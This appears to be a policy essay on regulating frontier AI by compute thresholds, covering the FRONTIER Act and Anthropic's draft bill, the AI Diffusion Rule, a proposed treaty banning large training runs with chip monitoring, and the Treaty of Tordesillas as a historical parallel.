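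The FRONTIER Act covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, and Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* reports that these developers' duties vary with their size. The bill's sponsors also tie coverage to large investments in AI research and development, which is closer to a spending test than to the states' revenue test.

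Section 9(b), the preemption clause, would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Other clauses preserve laws that apply to businesses in general, rules for those who deploy or use AI, protections for minors, and states' rules for their own purchases. Risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting are the core of SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, so little of those laws would survive apart from their whistleblower protections.

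The phrase "artificial intelligence developers" could cause a dispute over models trained with just under 10^26 operations. If it covers only the developers that the Act regulates, the federal government has authority over these three subjects above that threshold and the states have it below. If it covers every AI developer, a company that trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations has no duties under the Act, and no state can impose any on those subjects. A developer near the threshold would much prefer the broad reading. Congress could prevent the dispute by limiting the clause to developers with duties under the Act.

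### Anthropic's October draft

In October *Politico* published a third text, a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to members of Congress. The argument that followed was mostly about enforcement and state law, and much less about which models the bill would cover. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) compares the draft unfavourably with the FRONTIER Act.

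| | FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Anthropic's October draft |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | Must meet federal standards and hold a licence | Can certify themselves |
| Federal power to make new rules | Strong | Almost none |
| Who may halt a model | The executive branch, in an emergency | A federal court, if the Commerce Department asks |
| State rules displaced | New duties on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting | Much the same, plus state orders that suspend a model over catastrophic risk |
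| Main exceptions | Child safety, general laws, deployment and use, state purchasing | Child safety and some other laws |

Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to show an imminent risk of catastrophe, defined much as in the state laws, and explain in detail why nothing short of a halt would work. The judge would decide every point without deferring to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety group, objected that the draft does not require the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model running.

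The draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin concluded that the draft would probably make it harder to stop a dangerous model. At present, someone who fears a catastrophe can ask a state court for an order. The draft would remove that option, and the new federal one would be narrow.

Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI was milder. In Zvi Mowshowitz's roundup of reactions, he calls the text "a pretty reasonable AI safety bill", with better rules than FRONTIER on auditors' access to information. He also saw why someone who takes safety seriously might want a weak shutdown power, because a president who disliked a particular AI company could easily abuse a strong one. Anthropic had an obvious reason to worry about this after the June suspension, and Hashim describes the draft as the work of a company that "a capricious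 executive branch" had targeted.

That worry is reasonable, but it supports only part of the draft. A hearing within days, before a judge who could lift the order, would also protect a company from a hostile president, without requiring the government to prove that a catastrophe is imminent. Once one is imminent, a halt may be too late. Fear of a president doesn't justify taking powers away from state courts, which he doesn't control.

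Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said after the leak that the preemption language was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it.

### The dispute over 10^25

People in Washington also disagree about how low a federal threshold should be. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who served as Trump's adviser on AI, objects to a threshold of 10^25 operations. He says this is about 100 times less compute than current frontier models use and would cover start-ups.

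His first claim is that the frontier is at about 10^27 operations. Outsiders can't confirm this, but it is plausible, since a handful of models had already passed 10^26 by June 2025. His second claim is right as far as compute is concerned, because many start-ups can raise the $7 million or so that 10^25 operations cost.

The rest of the law determines whether those start-ups would have any duties. Supporters of the FRONTIER Act have the best answer to this concern, although their own compute threshold is ten times higher. In the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, one supporter argues that tying coverage to "substantial" spending on research and development lets smaller innovators get on with their work. A spending threshold would also work alongside a compute threshold of 10^25. A start-up that trained a model with 3 × 10^25 operations on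 a total budget of $20 million would cross the compute threshold but have no duties, because it would have spent too little. Sacks would have a much stronger case against a law with only a compute threshold.

His comparison with the frontier is also weaker than it seems, because a model doesn't become safer when someone trains a larger one. If better algorithms have the same effect as doubling compute every nine months, their effect from October 2023 to October 2026 equaled a 16-fold increase in compute. A model trained with 10^25 operations at the end of that period would be about as capable as one trained with 1.6 × 10^26 at the start, which is above the threshold Biden had just set for reporting to the government.

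Sacks could reply that the world has had time to adapt to models of that level and that society's defences have improved. This is a fair reply for abilities that have been widely available for years without much harm, but it is weaker for biological weapons, where defences such as vaccines take years to build. A low compute threshold with light duties for small firms seems the best compromise, since a short notice to the government takes little effort and follow-up tests can be reserved for models that give some cause for concern.

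The choice of compute threshold matters more when a federal law also preempts state law. If Congress sets a high threshold and leaves the states free, a state can still regulate the models below it. If Congress also preempts state rules for every developer, nobody regulates those models. People who want both a high threshold and broad preemption ought to explain why the models below it need no oversight.

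### One national rule or a minimum

A federal law can preempt state law as a ceiling or as a floor. Suppose Congress required developers to report serious incidents within seven days. As a ceiling, this rule would replace New York's 72-hour deadline with a slower one. As a floor, it would leave New York's deadline in place and override only California's 15-day deadline.

The case for a ceiling is mostly about cost. Matt Schruers, who leads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, wants one standard that companies can follow in all 50 states. He warned that states might define AI products differently and that small businesses would suffer most, at a panel covered in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). Londono (2026) makes a similar argument in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, written for the Cato Institute,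 a libertarian think tank, in response to Senator Maria Cantwell's framework for frontier AI. He thinks a federal law is worth having only if it unifies the rules, because America's experience with other digital technologies has shown that a patchwork is "costly, confusing, and self-defeating".

CCIA estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue, which CCIA's economist assumes would come from faster adoption of AI. The same analysis counts 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025, but very few of them concern training frontier models, and those few overlap heavily. The cost argument is therefore stronger for state rules on things like hiring software and chatbots, which the FRONTIER Act mostly leaves to the states, than for the rules on frontier training that the Act would displace.

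A better argument for a single national rule on frontier models is that a catastrophe wouldn't stop at a state border. The federal government also has the intelligence agencies and classified information needed to judge whether a model could cause one. Even Fiefia, who opposes broad preemption, would let the federal government handle catastrophic risks and leave fraud, deepfakes and children's safety to the states.

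Many safety advocates would reverse this division of work. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi would allow some preemption on content labels, deepfakes and child safety but almost none on frontier models. The opponents of preemption agree that Congress shouldn't override the states wholesale, but they disagree about which subject the states most need to keep. Fiefia considers which government is better equipped, while the safety advocates consider what happens if that government does nothing.

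Critics of preemption also have an objection unrelated to compute thresholds. They fear that Congress will pass a weak law and not revisit it for years, while the models keep improving and the states can't respond. Anthropic's October draft would have been especially bad in this respect, because it didn't let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for safe models. Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that works on AI auditing, said a law that preempts state safety rules should at least create a federal regime "that can evolve in time". Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, calls preemption of future state laws "anti-democracy" and thinks any bill that includes it should fail.

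A time limit is one way to answer critics, but the three years in the June draft satisfied few of them. In a letter, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states opposed it and predicted that the industry would use the clause in court to strike down state measures. Fiefia told the December panel that "three years is a lifetime in AI". Keith reports that Fiefia was criticising a clause in the FRONTIER Act, so the draft's time limit may have carried over into the bill.

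The FRONTIER Act meets the objection more directly by giving a federal agency the power to tighten the rules, but the agency must be willing to use it. Under a federal floor, states could set stricter rules even if the agency didn't, so a floor is safer for anyone who doubts that future administrations will care about the subject.

If federal law sets a floor that states may exceed, somebody must decide whether a state law is more protective than the federal one. Suppose a state requires reports within 24 hours but only for incidents that kill someone, while the federal law allows seven days and covers many more incidents. A court could compare the laws rule by rule, keep the 24-hour deadline for deaths, and apply the federal law to everything else. Comparing the laws as wholes would be simpler to describe, but a judge would have to weigh faster reporting against broader coverage.

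### Anthropic's change of position

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has moved toward the view that federal law should set a minimum standard that states can exceed. In a June 2026 essay, he wrote that it was time to go beyond transparency to "more serious and binding regulation". Bores quotes a framework the company published that month, under which Congress should preempt state law only if the federal rules matched or exceeded the framework's strongest measures. The October draft offered preemption with weaker rules. On 30 November Amodei published five principles for AI legislation and wrote that a federal bill "should primarily be a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas.

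The November essay also differs from the October draft on halting models. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Amodei would let the government block internal training runs as well as releases, through a defined administrative process meant to avoid arbitrary and secretive decisions. Parekh reads the principles as something close to a licence to train, which the government could refuse even without an imminent risk. In October, Amodei's company had wanted a judge to find such a risk first.

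In September, Amodei suggested two ways to slow the field: limit the compute that companies use for research on new capabilities, or block any model that reaches a certain capability without matching safeguards. He now prefers the second because it rewards a company for making its model safer, whereas a compute limit slows safe and unsafe developers equally. Compute could still help select which models to test, but this would work only if companies let the agency measure their models during training. That is why he also wants outside evaluators inside the companies, with nearly the same access as employees. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* adds that he proposes a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a powerful new model to develop its successor.

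It is too early to call this Anthropic's settled policy, because an essay commits a company to less than a draft bill does, and "most areas" leaves room for exceptions that Amodei hasn't listed. The company's position will be clearer once its next draft either keeps or drops the clause on state courts. The essay still helps supporters of state law by making it harder for the industry to claim that leading developers can't work under more than one set of rules.

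### Congress after the midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, with majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). In one exit poll cited in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice.

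Bills that the current Congress hasn't passed will lapse when the new one takes office in January. Trahan is already rewriting the FRONTIER Act. Her outline of 19 November turns section 9(b) into a floor, so more protective state laws would survive, but she hasn't released the full text. Lau and colleagues cite a *Politico* report that the new version also expands incident reporting and adds disclosure and audit duties for systems that help build their successors. Obernolte hasn't agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

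Trahan would then lose the bipartisan support that made the bill plausible, and she may need it. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so the Democrats are four short. To override a veto by Trump, they would need two thirds of each house, or about 31 more votes in the House and 11 more in the Senate. Trump has dismissed calls for regulation (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*), and his administration has spent a year trying to weaken state laws, so a floor gives him little that he wants. Trahan might have to offer a narrow ceiling, perhaps one limited to incident reports, to get a law at all.

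The Democrats haven't settled their approach either. As of October, Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become speaker of the House, had not ruled out a special committee on AI, but some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one to protect their jurisdictions. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want a permanent ban on AI too powerful for humans to control. A new cross-party caucus on AI safety has more than two dozen members and plans to help write bills.

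The states don't have to wait for Congress to act. Democrats also gained six governorships, and New York's registration rule takes effect on 1 January, two days before the new Congress begins. Until Congress passes a statute, the federal government can free frontier developers from that rule only by persuading a court to block it.

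## International limits on compute and the problem of undeclared training

The only law to divide AI internationally by compute was a US export rule, which the government dropped two days before companies had to comply. Researchers have since proposed treaties that would ban large training runs everywhere. Such a treaty would have to deal with unreported runs, which domestic laws mostly do not address.

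### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that controls exports, announced the AI Diffusion Rule on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. The rule, published as *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), expanded the existing controls on advanced AI chips and added a new one on the weights of some AI models. The controls were stricter for some countries than for others.

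Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* describes a first group of 18 allies, including Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom, that could buy chips with almost no restrictions. The third group was countries under a US arms embargo, such as China and Russia, which earlier controls had already targeted. Nearly all other countries were in the middle group, "from Switzerland to Saudi Arabia" (Rhodium Group, *Silent Saboteurs*, 2025).

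BIS capped each middle-group country's imports of advanced chips from 2025 to 2027. It set the cap in total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it works on. An Nvidia H100 scores 15,824, so the cap of 790 million came to about 50,000 H100s. According to the law firm Steptoe, a single customer could also buy about 1,700 chips outside the cap, and companies in a middle-group country could double their volume if their government reached an agreement with Washington. Companies that BIS approved individually had much larger allowances. *Computational Resource Control*, from the Indian defence institute MP-IDSA, puts them at just over 5 billion per company in each country by the end of 2027, or about 320,000 H100s.

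The cap wouldn't have stopped a middle-group country from training a frontier model, since 50,000 H100s at 40% utilisation perform 10^26 operations in about two months. But the country would have had to put its whole allowance into one project, and hospitals, banks and universities would have wanted some of the chips.

Under the rule, a company needed a US government licence to export the weights of a closed model, meaning one whose weights are not published, if training had taken 10^26 operations or more. Developers could decide for themselves where to send the weights of models trained with less compute. The rule didn't control the export of published weights, however much compute had been used in training.

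The grouping divided the European Union, with ten member states in the first group and seventeen in the middle one, so a company in Poland faced a cap that its competitor in Germany did not. On the day of the announcement, two European commissioners, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, said that they were concerned and that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. Some American analysts agreed that the rule was hard on friendly countries. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* called it "a technocratic tour de force" but raised concerns about the damage to allies and partners.

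The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation and harmed relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-class status. FDD's *Trump Administration Discards Proposed Framework for Preventing Diversion of AI Tech* (2025), from a hawkish Washington think tank, accepted that the rule had been too rigid toward allies. But it complained that the lack of a clear replacement would let China keep using gaps in the older controls.

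Commerce announced that it was repealing the Diffusion Rule but did not carry out the repeal. GAO, Congress's audit office, decided in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the press release announcing the repeal was itself a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury concluded that the Diffusion Rule was still legally in force in May 2026, although nobody was enforcing it. Pillsbury advised exporters to keep checking their sales against the rule because the government has five years to bring a case.

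One government had drawn this line between other countries and could abandon it with a press release. The countries in the middle group had no say in either decision. A treaty would at least give its members a say, though not necessarily an equal one.

### A draft treaty with a banned band and a monitored band

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit whose researchers think that artificial superintelligence built with present methods could well kill everyone. They define superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the full text of a treaty that the United States and China would lead.

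| Training run | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No report and no approval |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Report in advance, approval by inspectors, monitoring |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Ban, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| More than 10^23 FLOP of further training on a model that predates the treaty | Ban |

These limits are very low. The ban starts at a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and a hundredth of the threshold in the three state laws. DeepSeek-V3 was trained with more than three times the compute the ban would allow. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had already passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. People could keep using those models but could hardly improve them. With 10^23 FLOP, a firm could train Llama 3.1 405B on about 41 billion more tokens, about 0.25% of the number Meta used.

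Scher and colleagues also treat compute as only a stand-in for capability. Because they think a mistake could be fatal, they chose a limit below the level at which they expect danger, leaving some room for algorithms to improve during the years a negotiation would take. They point out that arms treaties have set limits below what countries already possessed. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, for example, required the naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships.

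The lower threshold imposes duties and also determines which countries have authority over a training run. A laboratory in France would answer only to French law for runs below 10^22 FLOP, but for larger runs it would need written approval from an American inspector and a Chinese one, both on site, and either could refuse. The inspectors would see the training code and data and check that the developer used only methods on an approved list, but they couldn't take any data away.

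A technical body would run the system under an executive council, whose first members would be the United States and China. The council would decide by consensus. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could change a compute threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. The draft treats any unauthorised training over the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. The EU's presumption at 10^25 FLOP is milder, because a provider can rebut it.

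### Proposals modelled on nuclear institutions

Other proposals draw on the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which came into force in 1970, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites to check that countries use their material peacefully. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) surveys several of them. Haydn Belfield wants countries to sign a "Secure Chips Agreement", which would follow the pattern of the NPT, and to create a counterpart of the IAEA for AI. He also proposes that countries put compute thresholds into their own laws, and that the United States lead a group of allies in building frontier AI together. Ramiah and colleagues propose a "pause button" that would require chips to be registered and make each chip stop working after a set number of operations.

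The draft by Scher and colleagues borrows a good deal from the nuclear treaties, but unlike the NPT, it would restrict the leading countries as well as the rest. Under the NPT, five countries that already had nuclear weapons kept them, at least for the time being, and the others promised not to acquire any in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology. A chips agreement that followed the NPT closely would let the leading AI countries continue while restraining everyone else.

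It also relies less on a neutral agency. The technical body would have to pass everything it learned, unfiltered, to the American and Chinese governments, and each would run its own verification with its intelligence services. Scher and colleagues think neither government would trust anyone else's analysis, and they are probably right. A smaller country might still prefer an agency like the IAEA, because its inspectors wouldn't report to one of two rival powers.

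### Why a treaty also has to count chips

A limit on training compute works on developers who report their training. The European Commission can at least check whether a declared figure is plausible, and it deals with companies that want to sell a product in Europe. A government that trains a model in secret gives inspectors no figure to check and may never sell the model.

Inspectors would have to discover a forbidden training run before it finished, because discovering it later may be useless. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that a model needing 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can then run on a few. Anyone with access to its weights can copy them, so even a government that deleted every copy couldn't prove it to a rival.

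Inspectors have a better chance of finding the chips than of detecting an undeclared training run. AI chips are expensive and specialised, and a large data centre uses so much power that it is hard to conceal. The draft agreement therefore adds a second threshold, on hardware. Any group of connected chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, may operate only in a declared, monitored facility. A single rack of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips exceeds this limit, but very few private individuals own that much computing capacity.

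Someone with an undeclared cluster of the permitted size, 16 H100s, could avoid the duty to report training at 10^22 operations, but would struggle to reach the banned range at 10^24. Working on 8-bit numbers at half their peak speed, the chips would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24. Training spread over many small sites weakens this safeguard, because no single site has to be large enough to declare.

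### How inspectors would find and watch the chips

The draft would first set up a register of chips. Within 120 days, each country would have to locate every cluster above the limit, bring it into a declared facility, and give the technical body a list of the chips with their location, type and serial numbers. It would have to update the list every 90 days and announce any transfer at least 14 days ahead. Large data centres could keep their sites and owners. The owner of a small cluster might have to move the chips into a larger centre and use them remotely, much as cloud customers do now. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors had seen them destroyed.

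A cluster must also be declared if its memory exceeds 1,280 gigabytes, the total for 16 H100s, even if its chips are slow. Limited memory makes it harder to train a large model, so this rule is aimed at distributed training. Barnett considers a memory limit the mildest of several possible responses. If it failed, governments could lower the permitted cluster size, but they would then have to search many more premises. They could also ask internet providers to look for unusual data traffic, or leave the search to their intelligence agencies.

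New chips are the easiest to track because so few companies make them. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the lithography machines needed to make those processors. Monitors could follow each chip from the factory to its data centre. China's own chip industry is growing, but it would face the same inspections if China joined the agreement.

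Chips already sold are a harder problem. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence agencies could find sites with 10,000 H100s or more. They aren't sure about sites with 1,000, and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be hard to find. The limit of 16 H100s is well below the size they are confident anyone could detect from abroad. Each country's police and regulators would have to find small clusters within its borders through sales records and compulsory reporting, and foreign governments would have to trust their findings.

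Once chips were in declared facilities, inspectors would still need to know what they were doing. Running a finished model would remain legal, and from outside it can look much like training one. With 2025 methods, training needs far more data traffic between chips than running a model does, so slow cables would make most training impractical. Ansari reports that software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy in cloud data centres where customers weren't trying to evade detection, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers who were. Chips that meter their own computation may take up to four years to develop and another four to become widespread. Until then, the draft relies on people and cameras at the site and would require chips that nobody can verify to be switched off.

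Whistleblowers might be the best source on a secret project, since a large training run needs skilled staff and some of them may be frightened of what they are building. The draft forbids retaliation against them and their families, voids any confidentiality agreement that would silence them, and has member countries offer them asylum. Nuclear inspectors also rely on tips, but the NPT does not protect informants from government retaliation. The draft does not offer rewards, because a government might see them as paying its citizens to betray it.

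### When the same model needs less compute

Better algorithms make both thresholds less effective by reducing the compute needed for a given level of capability. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that this amount falls to a third of its previous level each year. If the thresholds are meant to keep a particular capability out of reach, they have to fall at the same rate.

| Years after the treaty starts | Ban begins at | Largest undeclared cluster |
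|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 FLOP | 16 H100s |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP | 5.3 H100s |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP | 1.8 H100s |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP | 0.6 H100s |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP | 0.2 H100s |

Suppose a university department owns four H100s for protein research. It has nothing to declare in the first year. By the end of the second, it has to register the chips and either accept monitoring or move them to someone else's data centre, although it has bought no more chips and its research hasn't changed. After four years the limit has fallen to within the range of a fast gaming computer, and governments would be trying to supervise machines in people's homes. Scher and colleagues doubt this is possible and think it would be wrong anyway.

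The decline could also be much faster. Barnett cites estimates from 3 to 60 times a year, and at 60 the cluster limit would fall from 16 chips to about a quarter of one in the first year. Demand would probably grow as well. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, models how falling costs give more people a reason to acquire a capability. This widens the gap between what they want and what a treaty can allow.

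The alternative is to stop the algorithms from improving, so the draft restricts research on better training methods for general-purpose models, methods for training outside monitored sites, and more efficient AI chips. If the technical body prohibited a subject outright, nobody could publish on it, fund it or teach it. Scher and colleagues admit that banning research is normally a bad idea, but they think it is necessary here because a limit on compute alone would slow progress without stopping it.

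Restricting research shifts much of the burden from people who own computers to people who study AI. Enforcement might be feasible at first, since the leading companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff and inspectors could interview many of them. But millions of people have some technical knowledge of AI, and an important discovery might need only a few of them and ordinary equipment. Barnett adds that restrictions on human researchers would do much less good if AI systems could do the research themselves. The draft lets existing models run freely partly because, in August 2025, they didn't seem able to contribute much to AI research. Anyone negotiating a treaty now would have to reassess that judgement, which is more than a year old.

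### Objections and replies

Some countries would stay outside the treaty, and the draft would deny them AI chips and the machines to make them. Members could also add sanctions. Because there are so few suppliers, losing access would be a strong reason to join. Taiwan, where most of the chips are made, probably couldn't sign as a state, but it has let the IAEA inspect its nuclear sites for decades without being a party to the NPT. A greater danger may come before the treaty takes effect, because governments that expect a ban have a reason to build up hidden stocks of chips.

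The NPT has 191 parties, and four countries outside it have nuclear weapons: India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea, which left. Most people would call that a partial success. Scher and colleagues can't accept a similar record for AI, because they regard a single superintelligence anywhere as comparable to a nuclear war. Their treaty would therefore let members "disrupt, slow, or impede" a project by other means if sanctions failed. This could lead to a military confrontation, perhaps over a data centre that was doing something harmless. Scher and colleagues would reply that the alternative is worse, but this depends on their estimate of the danger, and the treaty would not be worthwhile to someone who puts the risk of extinction at one in ten thousand.

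Many governments would find the inspections intrusive. Companies would have to show foreign officials their code and data, and armies would have to convince a rival that their computers weren't training AI. But countries have accepted similar monitoring before. The United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's missile sites, and the IAEA has more than 1,400 surveillance cameras around the world. The draft allows less physical access at sensitive sites and relies more on instruments there. This would ease the armies' objection, but a rival would trust the result less.

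The inspections may be too weak in the United States and China, where they matter most. A member that suspected a secret site could ask for a challenge inspection, and the host would have to grant access within 24 hours. But the council has to approve the inspection by consensus, and both countries sit on it, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. The rule in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which inspired this procedure, is better because an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of its council vote against it, and the country under suspicion has no vote. If the United States or China used its veto, the other would have to rely on satellites, spies and informants, though the refusal would itself look suspicious.

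The last objection is that the treaty would create a monopoly. Only members could own large numbers of AI chips, two of them would control the council, and companies that had trained models above 10^24 FLOP could keep selling them while no newcomer could legally train a rival. Scher and colleagues focus mainly on political power in their reply. They expect that without a treaty, perhaps one to ten people would control superintelligence, whereas the treaty would prevent anyone from having it. The council could also admit more members, and outsiders could still rent monitored chips in member countries.

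That is a fair reply about superintelligence, but it doesn't help newcomers. A start-up in Brazil or India would have to buy access to old American and Chinese models for as long as the ban lasted, possibly decades. Members could require the owners of those models to license them on equal terms or to publish the weights of some of them. The draft requires neither, and a country deciding whether to join would have good reason to ask for one or the other.

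## Spain and Portugal, 1494 to 1750: a line that could not be measured

Two leading powers have divided an activity between themselves before, without consulting anyone else. In 1494 Spain and Portugal, the main seafaring kingdoms of Europe, agreed on a line through the Atlantic that gave each the sole right to explore, trade and conquer on its own side. The agreement remained formally in force until 1750, but for most of that time nobody could say exactly where the line ran.

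### The Pope's line and the one that replaced it

Columbus returned from his first voyage in March 1493, and the rulers of both countries asked Pope Alexander VI to confirm their claims. He answered with several bulls, or formal decrees. *The Philippine Islands, 1493-1803* (Blair and Robertson, 2004) prints them in English with the later treaties. Two of the bulls are titled *Inter caetera*. The one dated 3 May gave Spain the newly found lands without mentioning a line. The one dated 4 May drew a line from pole to pole, 100 leagues west of the Azores and the Cape Verde Islands, and gave Spain everything beyond it that no Christian ruler already held. According to Doctrine of Discovery, which publishes the Latin text, the Pope's officials probably wrote the second bull months after its stated date.

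The line the Pope drew to divide the world between Spain and Portugal lasted about a year. King John II of Portugal argued that a treaty of 1479 had already left ocean exploration to him, and that a line so far east would give his ships too little room on their way around Africa. In September the Pope extended Spain's grant to lands its ships might reach in the direction of India. EBSCO's *Treaty of Tordesillas* explains that the Pope's mediation failed largely because he so obviously favoured Spain, and that the two crowns then negotiated directly.

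Spain and Portugal signed the Treaty of Tordesillas on 7 June 1494, putting the line 370 leagues west of the Cape Verde Islands. Pope Julius II approved it in 1506, but the two countries had set the line themselves. Since neither could have imposed it alone, both had some reason to respect it.

In his introduction to Blair and Robertson's collection, the historian Edward Gaylord Bourne points out that neither the bulls nor the treaty extended the line around the globe. Portugal could explore eastward and Spain westward, and if their ships met on the other side of the world, the first to discover a place would probably own it.

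The negotiators defined the line by its distance from the Cape Verde Islands, which was only a stand-in for what the two crowns wanted. Portugal wanted a safe route to India, and Spain wanted the lands that Columbus had found. The negotiators put the line at what they took to be about halfway between the islands and those lands, without knowing what lay nearby.

The treaty did provide for mistakes. If a Spanish captain found land on the Portuguese side, Spain had to hand it over at once, and Portugal had the same duty. Columbus was away on his second voyage, so the treaty also created a temporary zone between 250 and 370 leagues from the islands. Anything his ships found there by 20 June 1494 would be Spanish, and anything found later would be Portuguese.

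### A distance without a starting point

The treaty had three defects. It didn't specify which of the Cape Verde Islands to measure from, although they span more than two degrees of longitude. It didn't define the length of a league. And it relied on longitude, which no sailor could measure accurately. A navigator could find latitude from the height of the sun or the pole star, but World History Encyclopedia's *Treaty of Tordesillas* notes that mapmakers of the time had no means of measuring longitude.

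The negotiators knew that someone would have to locate the line. They gave the two crowns ten months to send ships to Gran Canaria, with equal numbers of pilots and astronomers from each side. The ships would sail to the Cape Verde Islands and then due west, and the experts would sign a joint record of where the 370 leagues ended. If the line crossed land, the crowns would mark it with towers.

The ships never sailed. In April 1495 the Spanish rulers agreed to postpone the voyage because they thought it would be useless until someone had found land near the line. Experts were to meet on the border that July to agree first on a method for locating the line. Without a joint survey, each crown relied on its own mapmakers.

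The line could move a long way depending on how the treaty's gaps were filled. By the 1520s experts had several figures for the number of leagues in a degree of longitude at the equator. Sailors in both countries used 17½. An older figure, which Columbus had preferred, was 14 leagues and two thirds of a mile, or about 14.17 leagues. The treaty's 370 leagues come to 21.1 degrees by the first figure and 26.1 degrees by the second.

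The choice of island mattered nearly as much. Portuguese experts placed the eastern islands of Sal and Boa Vista 4 degrees west of Cape Verde, the African headland that gave the islands their name. They placed Santo Antão, the westernmost island, 8 degrees west of the headland.

| Starting island | Line at 17½ leagues to a degree | Line at 14.17 leagues to a degree |
|---|---|---|
| Sal or Boa Vista | 25.1° west of Cape Verde | 30.1° west |
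| Santo Antão | 29.1° west | 34.1° west |

The most easterly and most westerly results are 9 degrees apart, which is about 1,000 kilometres at the equator. The table uses degrees at the equator, which the treaty didn't specify, and degrees of longitude get shorter toward the poles. Three Spanish advisers who used 17½ leagues to a degree but measured along the latitude of the islands got just over 22 degrees instead of 21.1.

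### Why the quarrel broke out in Asia

The vagueness did little harm while both countries were busy elsewhere, but it caused problems once they both wanted the Moluccas, a few small islands in what is now Indonesia that were then the only known source of cloves.

Portugal captured the port of Malacca, on the Malay Peninsula, in 1511 and sent ships to the Moluccas that December. One of the captains, Francisco Serrão, stayed there and wrote to his friend Ferdinand Magellan. Bourne thinks Serrão probably exaggerated how far east he was. If the islands were as far east as he suggested, a ship might reach them more easily by sailing west from Europe, and they might belong to Spain.

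This second idea required a new reading of the treaty, in which the Atlantic line continued over the poles and down the far side of the globe, dividing the world in half. Magellan took the plan to King Charles I of Spain, soon to become Emperor Charles V. Magellan died on the voyage, but one of his ships returned in 1522 with a cargo of cloves, and Charles claimed the islands.

Extending the line into Asia reversed each side's interests. Moving the line west in the Atlantic gave Portugal more of Brazil, but it also moved the line west by the same number of degrees in Asia, which gave Spain more territory there. Spanish experts therefore wanted to measure from Santo Antão, and Portuguese experts from Sal or Boa Vista, which lie farther east. The Spaniards pointed out, with some justice, that the Portuguese king had wanted the line as far west as possible in 1494.

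Spain and Portugal could dispute the length of a degree in the same way. Three of Spain's advisers, the friar Tomás Durán and the pilots Sebastian Cabot and Juan Vespucci, recommended counting as few leagues to a degree as possible because this would serve the king. They settled for 17½ leagues only because sailors on both sides already used that figure.

### The conference at Badajoz and Elvas

In February 1524 the two crowns agreed to let experts decide. Each would appoint three astronomers, three pilots and three lawyers, and nobody would have a casting vote. The experts would meet on the border between the Spanish town of Badajoz and the Portuguese town of Elvas. All eighteen swore to put justice above their own interests. They had until the end of May, and neither crown would send ships to the Moluccas in the meantime.

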